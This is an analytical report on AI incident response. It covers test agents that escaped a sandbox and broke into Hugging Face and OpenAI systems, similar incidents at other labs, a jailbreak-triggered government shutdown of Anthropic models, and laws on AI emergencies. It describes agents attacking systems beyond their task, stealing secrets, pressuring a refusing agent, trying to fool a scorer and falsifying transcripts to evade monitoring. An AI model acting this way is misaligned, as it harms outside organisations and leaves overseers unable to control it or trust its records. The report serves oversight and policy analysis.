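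The 5.6-hour delay mattered because OpenAI's own network was still in danger. At 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. At 15:59 they took full control of a machine outside their sandbox, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. OpenAI later set limits of 30 minutes for notifying staff and another 30 for pausing. If those limits had applied to this alert, the test would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

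The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. There is no evidence that the agents used them to stop the tool from detecting intrusions, but an intruder who did so could also have prevented OpenAI from responding.

In a separate test that day, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left on the package service and used them to regain administrator rights. The clean-up therefore had to cover everything the agents had stored as well as the accounts they had created.

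Calling the first 188 hours "detection" is generous to OpenAI, because its employees had already detected the agents in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, the last of these 14 days before the alert that stopped the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in its blog post of the same day that they "should" have.

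More sensitive alarms would have only partly helped. In May, one team had information that another needed. In June, the staff on call knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but judged this acceptable during a hacking test. That judgement is more understandable than it now seems, because ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack, though only the targets in their tasks. A written trigger for any activity outside those targets would have removed the need to judge.

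### Hugging Face's side of the response

Hugging Face detected the agents first, even though it knew nothing of OpenAI's test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses an AI model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion by connecting several of them. This was difficult because, according to the company's later post-mortem, the successful route was hidden in the noise from thousands of failed attempts (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

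Staff closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, reported the break-in to the police and advised users to change their access tokens. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets. According to Constellation Research, the only customer-facing data the agents compromised was in five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.

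The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower.

To investigate the break-in, Hugging Face staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, too many to read by hand. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Few plans would have anticipated this problem. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

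Cybersecurity filters also obstructed Wijk and colleagues' use of GPT-5.6 Sol while they were working inside OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams more freedom to use its models, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intruder.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety filters on hosted models. A company could also apply in advance for a programme like OpenAI's, though a hosted model would still be a poor choice when the data is secret or the provider is itself a suspect. The fallback list in a contingency plan usually covers customers, but it should also include the tools the response team needs.

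### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

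The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But when one agent stopped for this reason, another told it to go ahead, and it did. Staff could not have relied on the agents to restrain each other. Because several agents were coordinating the attack, removing one of them might not have ended it.

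The investigation also corrected OpenAI's first explanation. On 21 July OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board, but lacked a way to make those answers look honestly earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check their methods. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

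The right fix depends on why the agents broke in. If they had only wanted the solutions, OpenAI could have hidden the solutions better, but that would not stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to deceive the scorer. A response team that settles on a cause in the first two days should expect to revise it.

The investigators had limited access, and they set out the limits in detail:

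- OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.
- The three researchers had six days on the premises. They began with about 285 transcripts and received a much fuller set of 1,196 only for their last visit.
- They could not question the experimental model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their saying so.
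- There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They also quote Greenblatt, who wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had fuller data. This supports their objection, since an investigation that ended after the first visit would have reached different conclusions. However, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they asked.

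The most important limit for judging the response is that OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were all outside the scope. The timings in this section therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's account, which it says it checked with CrowdStrike, a security company it had hired. Forlini notes that OpenAI has also not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. More may come out through the courts or state governments. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve its records.

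Those records may be unreliable. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. A plan for incidents involving agents should require records to be sent, as they are created, to a system the agents cannot reach.

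### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover this test in July. The company says the current version of that monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had regained internet access 88 hours before their first command on Hugging Face's servers.

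*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents, but criticises OpenAI for tending to confuse suppressing the symptoms of misaligned behaviour with making the models less misaligned. Catching the symptoms early is enough for a contingency plan to limit the damage, but OpenAI is likely to need the plan more often if its models remain misaligned.

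There are two other reasons to doubt the claim. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the behaviour seen in this incident. If the monitor in the claim includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the case it was tuned to find. The company's August publications also give no figure for false alarms, which matters because a monitor that alerted staff about every agent would also have caught this attack. A better test would use incidents that played no part in the tuning, such as those at other companies.

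The monitor also needs accurate records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. But the agents had to set up the deception with commands that remained visible, so a good monitor could have detected them.

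Even a perfect alarm depends on what people do next. Suppose that the monitor catches 95 per cent of such incidents and that staff stop the agents after half of the correct alerts. OpenAI would then stop

0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

of the incidents, or fewer than half. Improving the monitor to 99 per cent would add only two percentage points. If staff acted on nine correct alerts out of ten instead, the share would rise to about 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's record before 19 July suggests that the second improvement was the more urgent. The thirty-minute rule addresses that directly. Nobody outside the company has yet reported how well staff follow it.

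### Similar incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs from its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered other organisations' real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out as OpenAI's had.

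In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was genuine, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it in the hour it was available. A third model, used only for research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

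Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest cases dated from April, so Anthropic had taken about three months to detect them. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. Hugging Face had the staff and software to stop its intruder without help. Victims without those resources depend on the developer's warning, so a four-day gap between suspension and notification seems long.

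Meta disclosed a case of its own on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, which runs security tests for Meta, accidentally gave a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Two days later the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company contains its models, detects unusual behaviour as it happens and decides who may approve tests with weaker safeguards. Meta's and Anthropic's cases both began with a mistake involving an outside tester, so a developer's plan should cover tests that contractors run and give the contractors' staff authority to stop them.

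Google took longer to disclose its incidents. In September, Willison (2026) noted that the company had known since July of three cases in which a Gemini model entered real companies' systems, but had disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Anthropic published its own case even though its research model had also stopped because it determined that the target was real.

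## What happens when a widely used model is switched off?

OpenAI's experimental model had no customers, so shutting it down disrupted only the company's own research. A month earlier, Anthropic withdrew a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

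Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. At 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

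### What users lost

People using Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Claude model that stayed available. Somebody had to change the model name in the code of any program that called Fable 5 by name, unless a fallback was already in place.

Companies that resold the model had to withdraw it too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) recorded that Amazon's cloud service told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, and apologised. Both companies said that the other Claude models still worked, so most users still had a usable service, though with a weaker model.

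Evidence of serious harm is thin. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Another MP, Alistair Carns, wrote that British hospitals had been "piloting" the model, as CXM (2026) reported. Neither statement is a record of harm to patients. A hospital that had been trying a model for three days would normally still have its old way of working.

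Security teams had a stronger complaint because the withdrawn models were unusually useful to them. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). One source in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction can slow software repairs and split teams that include foreign staff. Those were predictions, and Techzine reported that some defenders, members of Glasswing, could still use an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

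### How access returned

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Customers who used it through other companies' cloud services waited longer.

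Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had in the meantime trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work on a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

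Users got back a slightly more restrictive model than the one they had lost. The new filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Was the order proportionate?

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that the government acted because it feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused (Fortune, 2026). Digital Today reported that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration considered the evidence sufficient.

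The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress in jailbreaking Fable 5. On the day of the model's release, a leader of the institute's testing team wrote that the team had got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, their method sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task. The institute called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

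Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses. The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and a Chinese developer. All eight could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness.

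Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, agreed that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had brought her in to assess the report and ran the tests on the eight models itself, so neither her assessment nor the tests are fully independent. But the government has not published evidence against either.

The disagreement is about how much harm the shutdown could prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from eight other models, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost none, even if the jailbreak is real. It could prevent more if the jailbreak was an early sign of a wider one, which would have given attackers abilities that no other public model had. The British results made that a reasonable worry, and were a better argument for a short pause than the Amazon report was.

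A short pause is easier to defend than an 18-day ban on every foreign national. The order covered engineers in allied countries and immigrants working in American companies, who were very unlikely to be spies. Axios noted that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. A narrower order might have missed a spy who used an ally's account. But if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, the actual order would also have missed a spy who used a stolen American account.

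Anthropic also made the outcome more likely by arguing that the jailbreak was harmless when it could have blocked the technique first and argued afterwards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The two sides disagree about how much chance the company had to act. An official described spending hours that morning trying to persuade it, while Herrera and Nolan's source said there was no sign before the warning that the government saw a threat.

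### Making a shutdown less blunt

Checking nationality would have been difficult even with preparation. Users' locations would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. If a model had 200 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and an identity check wrongly admitted 1% of the foreign nationals, one million people would still have access that the order prohibited. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. A company in that position will switch off the whole model unless the government accepts some errors.

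Other partial controls are more practical. A developer can prepare a switch that sends all requests about software weaknesses to an older model while the current model still handles translation, writing and ordinary questions. It can also keep a list of organisations whose identity and staff it has already checked. The switch would not have satisfied an order about nationality, but Anthropic could have offered it in the hours before the order arrived, when officials were still asking for a fix.

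Critical services need an exemption that works from the first hour of a shutdown. A list of candidates already existed in June, as Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos some weeks earlier. Anthropic then added about 50 more and told officials later, which damaged their trust in the company. The shutdown order exempted none of these organisations, and the first defenders waited two weeks for access. An exemption list is only useful if whoever orders the shutdown accepts it, so the developer should agree on any changes with the government beforehand.

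Customers had almost no notice. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the entry on Anthropic's status page, which was a link to the company's statement. The company could reasonably have sent a warning when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours before users lost access. Even 30 minutes would let customers save their work and pause automated jobs. Malicious users could also exploit a warning, so the plan should limit advance notice to customers the developer has vetted.

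A good notice also lists the affected models, what to use instead, and when the next update will come. In its statement, Anthropic named the affected models and explained the reason for the shutdown, but could promise only to restore access as soon as possible.

Anthropic could hardly promise more, because nobody had told it what it had to do. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called on the Commerce Department to explain what steps would remove the threat. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no known method can achieve this, so a restriction with that condition would have no foreseeable end.

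The condition that the government eventually accepted was easier to test, although "99 per cent blocked" can mislead. If every reworded request had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 versions would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A plan should therefore base its condition on what a persistent attacker can obtain, and include how quickly monitoring would catch someone who made 100 attempts.

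Anthropic has begun to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could make such decisions more predictable. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first, since weaker models gave the same help. Developers have an interest in low scores for their own products, so someone else should check the ratings.

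### Why dependence makes people hesitate

Fable 5 was an easy case in one respect, because it was three days old and few customers had rebuilt their work around it. A year later, the same order would have affected companies that had retrained staff, dismissed contractors and built products on the model.

Under the rule for acting, the threshold for a shutdown is the cost of the shutdown divided by the loss it would avert. Suppose withdrawing a dangerous model would avert a loss of $500 million. All figures in this example are invented.

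| Situation | Cost of shutdown | Shut down above |
|---|---|---|
| First week after release | $5 million | 1% |
| A year later, with no fallbacks | $100 million | 20% |
| A year later, with tested fallbacks | $10 million | 2% |

The model is equally dangerous in all three rows. In the second row, a careful manager who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster will leave it running, because users depend on it so much that a shutdown would be too expensive. Each customer who builds a working fallback slightly lowers the level of risk at which a manager would shut the model down, which helps protect everyone, including people who have never used it. Customers get no reward for providing that protection, which is a reason for developers to require fallbacks in contracts with their largest customers.

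Customers who depend on a model may also respond to a shutdown by changing suppliers. In August, five US senators wrote to the administration that customers who cannot predict restrictions "will plan around that uncertainty", and may avoid American models or choose Chinese ones. They added that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). That rise reflects what investors expected and is weak evidence of how many customers moved. Even so, the worry about losing customers gives developers and governments another reason to hesitate next time. Clear rules would help more than a promise never to intervene, because customers can prepare for a shutdown if they know its triggers and exemptions.

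### Which fallbacks survive?

For most users in June, the natural fallback was Opus 4.8, which came from the same company, needed no new contract and behaved similarly. But it also depended on the same servers. On 16 June, four days after the withdrawal of Fable 5, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed on about 10 per cent of requests for 37 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Opus 4.8 had another 42 minutes of raised errors that night. Such faults also occurred before the withdrawal, so users moving from Fable 5 may not have caused them.

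A rush of new users can overload a fallback model, though. If Opus 4.8 normally ran at 80 per cent of its capacity and Fable 5's users added another 30 per cent, demand would reach 110 per cent of capacity and about one request in 11 would fail. A developer should keep spare capacity for this, or decide in advance whose requests come first.

A provider may also retire an old model on schedule. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were retired on 15 June, after which calls to them returned errors instead of being automatically redirected to another model, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026), a news digest for Claude users. Anyone who had switched to them on Friday evening would have had to switch again on Monday.

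The more independent the fallback, the more kinds of trouble it survives and the more work it takes to prepare.

| Fallback | One model withdrawn | Developer's whole service fails | Same flaw found in many companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Works | Fails | Probably has the flaw |
| Another developer's hosted model | Works | Works | May have the flaw, or be withdrawn too |
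| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Works | Works | Keeps running, flaw included |
| Ordinary software or trained staff | Works | Works | Works, but more slowly |

The last column is the one that the events of June came closest to testing. Anthropic argued that its results for eight comparison models made the order unreasonable. Those results also imply that if the government had withdrawn every model that showed the behaviour in Amazon's report, users would have lost Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several other likely fallbacks along with Fable 5. The government did not do this, because officials thought that only models at the level of Mythos were a national security threat.

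Even so, on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. A customer who planned to replace one company's best model with the other's would have found neither generally available. Older models remained available, so a plan that needed only adequate performance would have worked.

When a flaw affects every model, switching to another one can leave the user as exposed as before. Suppose attackers discover wording that, when hidden in an email, makes any AI assistant forward a company's files. A firm that switches to another vendor's assistant is still vulnerable. It needs to stop letting any model read incoming mail until someone fixes the flaw, and to have staff who can handle the mail in the meantime.

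### What users should plan for themselves

A developer's plan cannot specify which of a customer's tasks matter most. Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, argued that the customer's system design determines whether a withdrawal causes an outage or a smooth switch. Much of that design takes little work if the customer does it early. The customer should keep the model's name in one setting that staff can change in a minute, and should test both the old and new models. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a further step, automatic routing. LLM Gateway, which passes requests to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter. Requests that named Fable 5 then returned a clear error, while the service's automatic routing skipped it.

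Customers may have to turn on such switching themselves. According to Anthropic's help pages, the company's apps move to another model automatically when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, but customers who connect their own software have to set this up. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code that normally means success. Software that checks only for error codes could miss the block, so a test should include blocked requests as well as a missing model.

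A contingency plan needs separate instructions for half-finished work. For example, an accounting firm's agent might have corrected 900 of 2,000 invoices overnight when its model is switched off. If the agent recorded each change outside the model, another model or a clerk can continue from number 901. If it kept track only in its conversation, staff may have to check all 2,000, because running the job again could correct the first 900 twice.

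A firm needs to test its fallback model more than once, because both models change and the same instructions can produce different results. It could send 5 per cent of its routine work to the fallback all year and compare the answers. This lowers quality slightly, but it keeps the second contract active and shows staff what the fallback does badly. For work where an error could injure someone, staff should also practise working without AI.

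Companies can prepare by reading their AI contracts before anything goes wrong. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* recommends checking the terms on export controls, ending access and moving data elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that companies may need to know the nationality of the staff who use AI. If a future order lets a developer keep serving only Americans, a team's foreign members could lose the model while their American colleagues keep it. The team would need to decide who takes over which work, and whether it is simpler for everyone to use the fallback.

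Governments that buy AI services face the same choices on a larger scale. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer called Britain's growing reliance on American companies in health, education and security a critical vulnerability. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that Britain train its own model for millions of pounds rather than billions. It would be far weaker than Fable 5, but as a fallback it would only have to keep essential work going for a few weeks. A department could test beforehand whether it can do that by running a clinic's letters or a benefits office's forms through it.

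## What does the law require, and what can governments order?

The order that took Fable 5 offline used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, because Congress had passed no law for withdrawing a dangerous AI model. LawAI, a legal research group, considered this a serious problem whether or not the order was wise. In its view, the government had to act hastily, relied on powers not designed for advanced AI, and gave the company no due process.

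A law on AI emergencies can require companies to have a plan, require them to report incidents, or allow officials to order action. It may do one of these without the others. A California law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish how they will respond to incidents and to report any that occur, but it does not let the state switch off a model.

### The laws already passed

California's *SB 53* was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". The law doesn't specify what the response should contain, so a vague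 paragraph might satisfy it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow and covers only four cases. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen during a test designed to provoke it.

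Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could qualify only as deception. Some agents had falsified their transcripts, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But investigators found only small trials of this falsification, which makes it harder to argue that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference for incident response is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists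 what a report must include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The list has no separate item for what the company has done to stop the harm or for who else is in danger, and the department could usefully add both.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that have signed it have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day limit, at least for the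 agents that ran on the model OpenAI sells.

The EU is also the only one of the three that can remove a model from the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure suits a regulator with weeks to build a case, and the Act sets no deadlines in hours for emergencies. The code also commits signatories to restrict or withdraw a model themselves if its risks become unacceptable.

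| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Duty to plan | Publish how the company responds to critical safety incidents | Similar to California | Assess and reduce serious risks; the code adds a written framework |
| Deadline to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
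| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | The Commission can request it and fine a developer that refuses |

American states have considered stronger laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. These laws may therefore have changed what companies publish more than how they respond.

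### How much does a deadline help?

Take the earlier intruder who breaks into 10 accounts an hour, and suppose that the developer does nothing. By the time a report is due in California, the intruder will have reached

10 × 24 × 15 = 3,600 accounts.

The figure is 720 under New York's deadline and 240 under a 24-hour deadline. A regulator who learns of the incident from the report can do little for the people already affected. The developer has to contain the incident, and the report mainly helps protect others, such as companies that run similar agents.

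The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of realising what its agents had done, which was faster than any of these laws would have required. The delay came earlier, while its agents were inside another company's servers and nobody at OpenAI knew. A shorter reporting deadline would not have prevented that delay, and it could give a company a reason to look less carefully for incidents. A duty to monitor models during tests would address the problem more directly.

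### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It had not become law by early December. The bill would make the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, responsible for writing rules on what developers must be able to do and for ordering them to do it in an emergency.

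The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

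The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a wider range of measures, matched to how serious and immediate the risk is. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". It closely follows a 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, which included five kinds of correction and fallbacks for users who depend on the model.

| Measure proposed in 2023 | Nearest measure in the bill | Must the rules require it? |
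|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Suspend an account or user | Yes |
| Limits on the rate of use | Slow the model, or reduce its computing power | No, only consider it |
| Limits on features | Disable or restrict a capability | No, only consider it |
| Limits on kinds of use | Suspend a pattern of use | Yes |
| Shutdown | Stop answers, end access or shut the system down | Yes |
| Fallback for users who depend on the model | Move them to a backup system or an earlier version | No, only consider it |

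The last column matters because a company can't slow down a model in an emergency if it hasn't already built the controls. The bill guarantees that the bluntest measures will be available but lets the Secretary decide whether to require several of the gentler ones. If the rules are weak, officials who want a proportionate response might find that the only quick option is to disconnect everyone. The most important omission is the fallback, because a shutdown does less harm when hospitals and other essential users have an alternative.

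### Would the bill have covered the incidents that prompted it?

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the awkward use of export law in June (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Its drafters could hardly have had that case in mind, and the bill fits it poorly.

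The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four types:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
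- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Nothing suggests that the break-in cost $100 million, but it does look like loss of control, and the altered transcripts could count as concealment. However, the definition applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

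OpenAI could reasonably argue that its agents never left a structured test, because they were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face and did so to try to satisfy the test's scorer. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an environment is not controlled once agents are running commands on another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

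The government's reading makes more sense. The exclusion is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every instance, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of the laboratory. But a company facing large daily fines would argue the opposite, and it might win. Congress could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a model affects any system outside the test. The Secretary could not make this change alone, because the bill lets the Secretary update its definitions of covered companies and technology, but not its definition of an incident.

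The bill might also not cover the experimental model that most of the agents ran on, because OpenAI had never offered it to customers. If each model must meet the tests for outside access and revenue by itself, that model would be excluded. So would Fable 5, which was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. A court might instead assess all of a company's large AI systems together. The Secretary could also settle this by rule, and should, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released.

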